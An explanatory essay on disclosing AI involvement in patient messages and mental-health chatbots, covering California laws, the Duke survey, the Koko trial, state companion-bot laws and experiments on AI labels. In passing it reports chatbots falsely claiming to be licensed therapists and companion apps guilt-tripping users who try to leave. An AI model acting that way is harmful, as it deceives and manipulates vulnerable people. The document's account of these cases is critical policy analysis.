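The most popular disclosure was the shortest of the five, and Cavalier and colleagues reported that Duke was adopting it. A third of participants preferred it, a clear lead when an even split would give each option 20%, but two-thirds preferred something else. The staff who wrote the options also wanted patients to feel comfortable with automated tools, and a preference ranking favors comforting wording. It doesn't measure whether people understand from the sentence what the AI did.

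They could easily misunderstand the sentence. It is accurate if Dr. T. wrote the reply and software corrected the grammar, but it reverses their roles if AI wrote four paragraphs and Dr. T. changed a date. It doesn't mention AI, and "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker, a template or dictation software.

A defender could reply that "written by" indicates who is responsible for the message. People say that a minister wrote a letter that an official drafted, and few feel deceived. This defense may be fair when Dr. T. has checked the reply line by line and would defend every sentence. It is harder to accept when a patient takes the words as evidence of how long Dr. T. spent on their case.

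AB 3030 requires no notice if Dr. T. or another licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. Without that review, Duke's sentence would almost certainly fall short of the law, because it doesn't indicate that generative AI produced the message or explain how to reach a human. It also names a doctor who never saw the text as its author, which might violate AB 489, another California law, in force since January 2026. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, AB 489 bars generative AI tools from using misleading titles or phrases that imply clinical authority. Duke is in North Carolina, where AB 3030 doesn't apply.

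A more accurate disclosure needn't be longer. "AI drafted this message, and Dr. T. checked it before sending" has 11 words, two fewer than the favourite in the Duke survey. The patient learns what the AI and the doctor each did, and Dr. T. can't honestly send it without checking the draft. The Duke survey doesn't show how patients would rate this wording, although other experiments have tested labels that credit a human and an AI together. For a message that no clinician has seen, the version with the nurse's telephone number is better.

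### Whether a clinician's review should remove the notice

The exemption makes sense if the main concern is who is responsible for the message. A doctor who corrects a draft and sends it under their own name is responsible for it, much as they would be for a letter a trainee drafted. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have messages reviewed. If reviewed and unreviewed messages had to carry the same notice, clinics would gain nothing under this law by checking them.

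Human review can also make a large difference to accuracy. *For the record*, a paper reviewing software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The benefit may be smaller for patient messages, because a doctor checking a note was usually in the room for the conversation, while a doctor checking a reply to a patient they haven't seen for a year has less to compare it with. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what isn't there. A reply can read well even if it leaves out "go to the emergency department if the pain spreads".

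The main practical objection is that a tired clinician may approve whatever the software produces. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

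Those figures don't apply directly to clinic messages. The suggestions were fake, and errors were far more common than a clinic would tolerate. A written reply also gives its reader more to dispute than a category on a scan. But fluent text might make a reader less careful than a bare category does, a possibility the review calls plausible but untested.

Evidence from messages themselves is more reassuring. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. In the examples, they kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance, which suggests they weren't approving drafts without checking them. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*,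 found a similar pattern across real-world pilots. Clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before sending.

But none of these figures counts the errors that clinicians missed. A doctor can rewrite half a reply and still miss a wrong dose in the other half. The pilots also took place when the technology was new and the drafts were poor enough that clinicians had to pay attention. As drafts improve, clinicians will probably edit less, and it will become harder to tell from their edits whether they are still reading closely.

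Volume matters too. If a health system sent a million AI-drafted replies a year, 1% contained a dangerous mistake, and reviewers caught nine in ten of those, 1,000 would still reach patients. Doctors also make mistakes in messages they write themselves, so this doesn't prove that AI drafts are worse. But "a clinician reviewed it" is a weak guarantee without some idea of how good the review was. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a 2026 study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, notes that supervised drafting assumes reviewers catch every critical error, and that they do worse under real workloads. Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, called a human in the loop "not a panacea" when she made the case for the bill.

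Even with perfect review, patients may be wrong about who wrote to them. In the Duke survey, unlabeled replies scored about the same as replies labeled as human-written. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people may assume a human author unless told otherwise. Guo and colleagues report that participants in several studies often couldn't tell AI replies from human ones. Leaving out the notice therefore probably lets patients go on wrongly believing that a person wrote the message.

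Believing that the doctor wrote the message is fairly harmless if the patient only wants to know whether to take a tablet. It matters more when the message is personal. In the Duke survey, the AI's biggest advantage was in how cared for people felt, and a patient who reads three warm paragraphs may well conclude that their doctor spent time thinking about them. The doctor may have spent 20 seconds on the reply, and reviewing its facts doesn't correct the patient's impression.

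Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, who wrote the bill, argued that patients "struggle to understand who they are communicating with". That worry applies to reviewed drafts as much as to unreviewed ones. The legislature seems to have considered a compromise in which reviewed messages would carry a label saying that AI generated them and a human reviewed them. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) of AB 3030 describes this label, apparently left over from an earlier version of the bill, but also lists the exemption as a recent amendment. The final law includes the exemption but not the label.

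The compromise looks better than what replaced it. Clinics would still benefit from review, because they could tell patients that a clinician had checked the message, and patients would know how it was produced. Cavalier and colleagues also favour disclosure, because patients have a right to know the source of information about their care and disclosure lowers satisfaction only slightly. Hospitals may reasonably worry that patients would stop noticing a label that appeared on every reply. But a clinic that wants to be open with its patients can already label reviewed messages too, since AB 3030 allows it.

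## Mental health and companion chatbots: American state laws and the Koko trial

Koko is a free online service where people in distress describe a problem anonymously and other users write back. On 6 January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The test had run for a few days in October 2022 and covered about 30,000 messages. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, a user answering someone's post could have "Koko Bot" draft a reply, and could then edit, send or reject it.

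Morris reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people had written alone, and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Koko stopped the test anyway. Morris wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine ..." and that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty."

The thread drew more than eight million views and much anger. Many readers concluded that Koko had let a machine counsel vulnerable people and told them only afterwards. Morris then told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said that users had learned about the AI when they signed up and that each AI-assisted reply carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that recipients saw this notice but no details of what the bot had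 done.

If Morris's second account is right, recipients were shown the notice and still preferred the AI-assisted messages, which nearly reverses the lesson that made Koko famous. But the notice was vague, much like Duke's "automated tools". Someone who had never heard of GPT-3 could have thought Koko Bot was the program that delivered the post.

### Consent, and what the test could show

Koko didn't submit the test to an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people before it starts. Morris said the test was exempt from informed consent, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo that people seeking mental health support are vulnerable and that anyone trying new technology on them should "overly disclose what you're doing". A second report in the database quotes Koko's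 promise that it "connects you with real people who truly get you".

The notice on each message was an identity disclosure, which is different from consent. Recipients saw it only when they got the reply, too late to ask for one written without AI. Someone who came to Koko for the company of strangers might have minded that lack of choice more than the quality of the wording.

The test also couldn't measure the effect of the notice, because only AI-assisted messages carried it, so its effect can't be separated from that of the wording. Helpers chose when to use the bot and which drafts to send, so the AI-assisted messages may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as the kind of problem they answered. Morris had no official data to share, and the disappointment he described was his own team's. A controlled test would randomly assign both who wrote each message, a person or the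 AI, and whether it carried the notice.

### Experiments with labelled sympathy

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation from their own lives and received a reply from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another person. A label attributed the reply to AI or to a person, regardless of which had written it. Participants felt more heard by the AI's replies than by the human ones, but less heard when the label said the reply came from AI. The Duke survey found the same pattern for clinic messages.

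*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told participants that either a human or an AI had written them. People found replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it lower.

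The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. That makes sense, because "my heart aches for you" is partly a claim about the sender, and an AI label makes that claim less believable. An observation such as "You lost your job and your routine in the same week" can be accurate and useful whoever writes it. Disclosure might have a smaller effect on a chatbot that relied more on such observations, although the studies didn't test that as a remedy.

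People may still prefer a well-written AI reply when it is labelled as AI. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht had 556 people compare AI and human replies to other people's experiences. The participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate even when they knew who had written each one. But the replies were meant for someone else, and sympathy from a machine may be harder to accept when it is meant for you.

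Professionals also seem to care who wrote a reply. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists to rate replies to letters in a newspaper's advice column. Experts had written half of the replies and GPT-4 the other half. The raters guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, about as often as chance. On a scale from 1 to 5 for emotional empathy, the AI's replies averaged 3.45 and the experts' 3.05. But replies that the raters thought were by AI averaged 2.42, while those they thought were by experts averaged 4.12.

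That gap of 1.7 points is very large (Cohen's *d* of roughly 1.9), and bias against AI probably explains only part of it. The researchers didn't assign labels, so the raters may have disliked a reply before concluding that a machine wrote it. The study also recruited fewer people than planned. It is better evidence that clinicians associate poor advice with AI than that an AI label would lower a message's rating by 1.7 points.

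All of these experiments measured reactions to short texts, so they can't show whether someone who gets labelled support every night for three months ends up less depressed, or more dependent on it. Many people now use chatbots in roughly that way. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* cites a poll in which about three in ten Americans aged 18 to 29 had turned to AI chatbots for mental or emotional health advice in the past year. Nearly 60% of the adults who had used one for mental health didn't follow up with a human professional.

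### Counting the state laws

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 American states in 2026. Far fewer became law, and published totals of these laws differ because the laws do different things.

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the companion-chatbot laws passed by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All 12 require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

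The same article lists eight states with laws specifically about mental health chatbots: Delaware, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. This list may be incomplete, since the article's count is "at least" eight. Rhode Island is on both lists, so 19 states had at least one law of either type on that date.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) reaches a different figure by counting bans. Its list, from November, adds Colorado and leaves out Delaware and Utah. Utah is not on it because the state allows mental health chatbots that follow certain rules.

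### California's companion law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a company can't avoid the law simply by calling its product an assistant. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, as well as some video-game characters and some voice-controlled speakers.

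A clinic's booking chatbot is therefore outside the law. A symptom chatbot that starts afresh each time probably is too, since it doesn't sustain a relationship. A wellness chatbot that remembers what you told it last week and asks how you slept is much more likely to be covered. ChatGPT may be covered as well. The industry group TechNet objected that the bill's definition covered general-purpose models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its analysis of the bill, *SB 243* (2025), that covering these models was essential because people form strong attachments to them.

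The operator must clearly notify adults that the chatbot is artificial only if the chatbot would otherwise mislead a reasonable person into believing it was human. The law firm Skadden points out in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway.

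The operator has additional duties to users it knows are minors. It must always tell them that they are interacting with AI. During a continuing interaction, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Because these duties depend on the operator knowing that the user is a minor, a 15-year-old who claims to be 30 may never see a reminder.

The version of the bill before the committee in July 2025 required a notice to all users at the start of every interaction and every three hours. It also required operators to take reasonable steps against features that push people to keep chatting, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals. The final law requires the timed reminders only for users known to be minors and drops the rule on rewards.

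SB 243 lets a person who suffers an actual injury from a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. TechNet complained that a technical glitch could make a company liable for missing one three-hour reminder. The claimant would still have to show that the violation caused an injury, which sounds difficult to do when a single reminder was late.

California has since gone further. On 10 September 2026, the governor signed another law, SB 1119, which limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A time limit acts on dependence more directly than a reminder does, because it ends the conversation.

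### Utah's mental health law

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, covers generative chatbots whose conversations resemble those with a therapist. It applies only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. It doesn't cover apps that offer only scripted material, such as guided meditations.

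As enacted, the law requires a clear statement that the chatbot is AI and not a human on three occasions: before the user can first use it, at the start of a conversation after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks whether AI is involved. The schedules differ a good deal from one state to another:

| Law | When the chatbot's operator must disclose that it is AI |
|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Before first use, after more than seven days away, and on request |
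| California SB 243, adults | If a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human |
| California SB 243, known minors | Always, with reminders at least every three hours in a continuing interaction |
| New York's companion law | At least every three hours |

In Utah, someone who talks to a mental health chatbot every evening gets the notice on the first day and may not see it again for years, while someone who opens it every other Sunday gets it each time. The rule makes sense if the aim is to remind users who may have forgotten that the chatbot is an AI, since occasional users have had longer to forget. It makes less sense as a protection against dependence, because daily users are more likely to be dependent.

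Utah's approach at least reduces the risk of banner blindness. It also puts the first notice before the user has confided anything, so someone about to describe an affair or a drinking problem can still decide not to.

### Illinois and the bans on AI therapy

Utah allows a mental health chatbot to operate if it discloses that it is AI, but in Illinois disclosure isn't enough. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, such as keeping records, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, talk with clients therapeutically, or produce treatment plans that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

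It is hard to decide what counts as therapy. The Illinois law exempts peer support, religious counselling, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Koko's human helpers might fit the exemption for peer support, but it is unclear whether a reply that GPT-3 wrote and a volunteer approved would. A general chatbot that explains how to slow your breathing during a panic attack is close to a self-help book, but it moves closer to therapy if the user comes back every night and it starts asking about their childhood.

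A ban of this kind also gives companies a reason to write disclaimers. A firm can rename its AI therapist a "wellness companion" and add "this is not therapy" without changing the conversations, which would leave users facing the same risks. Whether that works legally will depend on how closely regulators look at what the product does.

### Claiming a licence

Some chatbots disclose that they are AI and then claim to be a psychiatrist. California's AB 489 addresses the second claim by applying the state's existing limits on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits any term or phrase, in an AI system's advertising or in how it functions, that implies its advice comes from a human with a healthcare licence. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the profession's licensing board can act on it.

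A chatbot called "Dr. Maya, board-certified psychiatrist" would clearly break the rule. "AI wellness coach" would probably be allowed, since coaching doesn't require a healthcare licence. "AI doctor" is harder to judge. "AI" makes clear that no human is involved, which weakens the case that the name violates the second prohibition, but "doctor" could still violate the first.

The law covers how the system functions as well as how it is advertised, so a careful home page isn't enough. If a user asks "Are you a real therapist?" and the chatbot answers that it trained at Stanford and has practised for 12 years, a banner reading "AI-generated" doesn't remove the false claim. The user might reasonably think the banner describes the technology and a therapist is behind it.

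According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado's companion law restricts claims about licensed professionals outside health too, including attorneys. It also applies to a wider range of conversational bots than California's companion law, because a bot doesn't have to sustain a relationship to be covered. The law takes effect in 2027, and the state's attorney general published proposed rules for it on 11 August 2026.

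The best-known enforcement cases concern Character.AI, a platform where users talk to characters created by the company or other users. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania asked a court to stop the platform's owner, Character Technologies, from practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, which predates the chatbots by decades. The act doesn't require the state to prove that anyone was harmed, which is a considerable advantage when the evidence is private conversations.

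Kentucky had sued Character.AI and its founders in January. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports allegations that some chatbots called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claims.

Character Technologies has since filed for bankruptcy. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for users in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company holds private conversations about users' mental health, and a buyer could reverse the limits the company has voluntarily placed on minors. People who confided in a character that called itself a therapist may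 have assumed it had a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a private lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. If courts accept that argument, a company could be held liable when its chatbot does a clinician's work, even if the chatbot never claimed to be a clinician.

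### Whether reminders help or hurt

Supporters of repeated reminders expect them to prevent confusion and dependence. According to the Californian committee's analysis, people can easily mistake a modern chatbot's rapport for a human's. The analysis describes a Belgian father who confided his fears about the climate to a chatbot called Eliza, came to believe that Eliza was a real person, and took his own life. On dependence, the Transparency Coalition, which backed the bill, wrote that companion chatbots keep context between sessions and so seem to "know" the user, and it wanted frequent notices for that reason.

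These accounts explain why legislators were alarmed, but they are weak evidence for reminders because they don't show what would have happened if the person had seen one. The committee also undermined part of its own case when it responded to TechNet's argument that few people mistake a general-purpose chatbot for a human. It answered that the bill was "not about tricking users into thinking a chatbot is human" but about emotional harm. A notice that says "I am not human" can reduce dependence only if people become dependent partly because they have forgotten what they are talking to.

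Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that dependence mostly doesn't work this way. As UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument, people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human but become attached anyway.

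Other research supports that part of their case. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users' conversations mattered to them emotionally even though they knew they were talking to an AI. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* also describes how such conversations can become meaningful to people who understand the technology.

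Laestadius and Campos-Castillo then argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a chatbot isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to create closeness. Both steps are plausible, but if users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder would have to make them confide more than that knowledge already does. The two researchers don't cite a study showing this.

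Their other concern is distress, because some users draw comfort from a chatbot and feel sad that it is artificial. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), who felt there was nobody else, said, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". A pop-up reminding someone of this at such a moment could easily hurt them. Interviewed by Higley for *Ask the expert* (2026), Campos-Castillo also warned that telling isolated people their companion can't be reached in this reality might encourage some to think of leaving it by suicide. That warning rests on very few cases, including a young person's final message, but the possible harm is grave.

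The reminder's wording probably matters. Higley reports that New York's must include the statement that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". For someone who has just described a bereavement, that is much harsher than "You're chatting with an AI". Experiments by Rubin and colleagues give some reason to expect this, since the AI label did the most damage to messages of shared feeling. The European Commission lists conversations with distressed users among those likely to need periodic reminders, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to harm those users.

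A randomised trial offers some indirect evidence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with other people.

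Legislators could take some encouragement from that. If the chatbot influences people because they see it as human-like, reminding them that it is AI might weaken its influence, though the good effects could weaken along with the bad. But the trial didn't test the effect of reminders, and the link between perceived human-likeness and influence is only a correlation.

Neither side has cited a trial that randomly assigned companion users to see reminders or not. Such a trial could compare a notice at the start, a notice every three hours and New York's statement about emotion, then measure distress soon afterwards and use over the following months. Without that evidence, the arguments that reminders reduce dependence and that they increase it are both mostly reasoning. Interviews and the labelling experiments give somewhat better support to the concern that reminders may hurt users who are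 already distressed. The best-supported claim is that reminders help confused users, because a person who thinks the chatbot is human needs to be told.

The three-hour rule may matter less than either side supposes. The committee cites an estimate that the average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on the platform. A teenager who spent those two hours in a single sitting would still not reach the first timed reminder. The rule affects only the heaviest users, who probably include the most dependent and the most isolated.

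The reminder rule also doesn't restrict the features that keep people talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as guilt. A chatbot can plead with a 14-year-old to stay and still comply with the rule if it announces every three hours that it isn't human. Several newer state laws restrict manipulative engagement with minors, which seems more likely to help.

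California's SB 243 requires a reminder *at least* every three hours, so a chatbot can give one sooner. Operators can avoid some of the possible harm by scheduling it early, during small talk, so that the three hours restart before the conversation turns painful. If a user mentions suicide, the law separately requires the operator's protocol to include a referral to a crisis service, and that referral should come before any reminder.

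## The same medical advice labelled as a doctor's or as AI's

People may reasonably value sympathy less when they learn that a machine wrote it, but the source shouldn't matter for advice about acid reflux, which is equally right or wrong whoever wrote it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments that tested whether people treat medical advice this way. Everyone read the same advice, and only the label changed.

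The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. The second had 1,230, who matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Reis and colleagues preregistered both, recording their analysis plans in advance. Participants read four exchanges between a patient and an online health service, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group was told that a doctor had written the replies, another that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor had revised and added to a chatbot's replies. Only the third label was true, because ChatGPT had drafted every reply and a physician had then edited it and checked it for accuracy.

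Any mention of AI lowered most of the ratings. The table gives the size of the drop, as Cohen's *d*, compared with the doctor's label:

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.28 (AI), 0.29 (human plus AI) | At least 0.21 |
| Empathy | 0.27 (AI), 0.26 (human plus AI) | At least 0.21 |
| Comprehensibility | No significant difference | No significant difference |
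| Willingness to follow the advice | Not asked | At least 0.31 |

Participants found the "AI" explanation of colonoscopy just as clear as the "doctor's", but they were less ready to believe it. This suggests that they weren't simply marking AI down on everything.

In the first experiment, participants rated advice labelled as coming from both a doctor and AI no higher for reliability or empathy than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. The combined label that California considered and dropped may therefore not have pleased patients any more than one naming only AI, and the same may be true of a sentence such as "AI drafted this message, and Dr. T. checked it before sending".

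Other evidence on adding a clinician is more favourable. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 American adults, who were more likely to trust and choose medical AI when a clinician was present. Part of the difference may come from emphasis, since Reis and colleagues described their joint source as a chatbot whose replies a doctor had revised, which made the doctor's role secondary. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted a human and an AI together more once they were assured that humans would always make the decision.

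### How large a *d* of 0.31 is

Assuming bell curves with equal spread, as before, the chance that a random person who saw the doctor's label is more willing to follow the advice than a random person who saw the AI label is

Φ(*d* ÷ √2) = Φ(0.31 ÷ 1.41) = Φ(0.22) ≈ 0.59

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. That is about 59%, and the two groups' ratings overlap by about 88%. An effect of this size is real, but you could easily miss it when talking to a handful of patients.

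At the end of their second experiment, Reis and colleagues also let participants save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies. Participants didn't know the service was fictitious. The link was saved by 19.3% of those shown the doctor's service, 18.5% of those shown the AI's and 22.9% of those shown the combined one. Neither the AI service nor the combined one differed significantly from the doctor's.

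With 410 people in each group, the comparison between doctor and AI has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a modest drop in saving could have gone undetected. But if the AI label had discouraged saving as strongly as it lowered willingness, only about 12% would have saved the AI's link, and the data make a drop that large unlikely. People seem to have been curious about a service whose advice they were slightly less willing to follow. Saving a link didn't commit them to anything, though, unlike taking a tablet or booking a colonoscopy.

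### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) varied what the advice recommended as well as who gave it. In July 2025, the researchers showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which someone asked for health advice from a licensed nurse answering through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

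Two of the conversations came in an intuitive and a counterintuitive version, and both versions were accurate. Someone trying to lower their cholesterol heard either that they should cut saturated fat or that full-fat dairy was fine if they ate fewer carbohydrates. Someone with chest discomfort heard either that they should seek emergency care at once or that, given the details of their case, a heart attack was unlikely and they should treat acid reflux. These were the average ratings:

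| | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Whether the patient should take it (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

Source and intuitiveness affected credibility ratings about equally, each accounting for roughly 3% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Intuitiveness had more effect on ratings of whether the patient should take the advice, accounting for 5% by the same measure, compared with 1% for source. Calculated from the published confidence intervals, the gap between the human nurse and either AI on that question is only about 0.2 standard deviations (*d*).

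Participants probably found surprising advice less credible because most readers can't check medical advice, so they compare it with what they already believe. This is reasonable, since a surprising claim needs better evidence than a familiar one, even from the same person. Participants discounted surprising advice by about the same amount whether it came from the nurse or from AI. They rated intuitive advice 0.20 points more credible than counterintuitive advice for cholesterol, and 0.48 points more credible for chest pain, where wrongly staying at home could be fatal.

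A clinic that worries about the AI label should therefore worry at least as much about unexpected advice. If an AI message gives a patient advice that sounds wrong, such as to keep exercising with a sore back, a sentence explaining why might restore more credibility than the label takes away. Landrum and colleagues recommend extra explanation for such advice, but they didn't test it.

Participants rated the AI about equally on every measure whether it was labelled an AI nurse or ChatGPT. They rated both well below the human nurse for competence (*d* = 0.58 for the AI nurse). All three still scored above the middle of the scale.

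Participants who were more sceptical of medicine, agreeing with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do", tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (correlation 0.18). Scepticism was not significantly correlated with how competent participants found the human nurse (−0.08) or ChatGPT (−0.04), but more sceptical participants tended to find the human nurse less trustworthy (−0.13).

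Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse gave sceptics medical knowledge from outside the medical establishment. Consulting an AI may also feel more like finding something out yourself than taking a professional's orders. ChatGPT is equally independent of the establishment, but the researchers described it as a general tool that wasn't built for medicine, which might explain why sceptics didn't favour it.

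This account is plausible but untested, and the analysis was exploratory. The correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings. The advantage might disappear if the AI nurse sent its messages under a hospital's logo, because it would then be part of the establishment that sceptics distrust.

### Why an AI label lowers ratings

Researchers often call the penalty algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software even when it is good. The term comes from 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. There is also evidence of the opposite, algorithm appreciation, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites work on both. Participants in the labelling experiments saw no mistakes, so algorithm aversion in the original sense can't fully explain their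 ratings, and they must have had doubts about AI before the experiments began.

Uniqueness neglect is a more specific explanation. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed that people resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is particular about their own case. A patient might accept that a chatbot knows the usual dose of a medicine but doubt that it has taken their kidney disease into account. Reis and colleagues suggest telling patients that the AI uses the personal details they provide, which would help only if the AI did use them.

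In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine being the patient in four eye consultations. The doctor worked without AI, used AI that highlighted features in the scans, or used AI that also suggested a diagnosis. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the decisions averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Concern that the doctor would neglect the patient's particular circumstances rose from 2.96 without AI to 3.24 with a suggested diagnosis.

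Trust fell and concern rose, as uniqueness neglect would predict, but this doesn't prove that the concern caused the loss of trust. The rise in concern was no longer significant when the analysis included people who had misunderstood what the AI did. Willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the groups.

A second experiment with 570 people varied when the doctor consulted the AI. If the doctor looked at the scans and the AI's output together, trust was 0.64 points lower when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features. The gap was 0.18 points if the doctor formed an opinion before consulting the AI. In the first experiment, participants had said they feared a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor.

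Tools that draft replies to patients use the less popular order, in which the AI writes first and the doctor reads the draft afterwards. A clinic can't truthfully tell patients that the doctor reached an independent view unless it changes how its doctors use the tool.

Some people doubt AI because it can't be held to account. One participant in a survey for *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information through Behavioral and Physiological Sensing* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trusted professionals more because they have "moral and professional obligations about not giving misinformation". A patient who sees an AI label on an unreviewed message correctly learns that no professional has accepted that obligation for its wording, and to that extent it is sensible to trust the message less.

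But the penalty also appears where AI has no part in the advice. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed fictitious advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 American adults. Some advertisements said that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, and others didn't mention AI. Mentioning any of these uses lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy, with *d* between 0.16 and 0.34. Willingness to book an appointment fell by 0.28 when the AI was used for administration, 0.40 for diagnosis and 0.41 for treatment.

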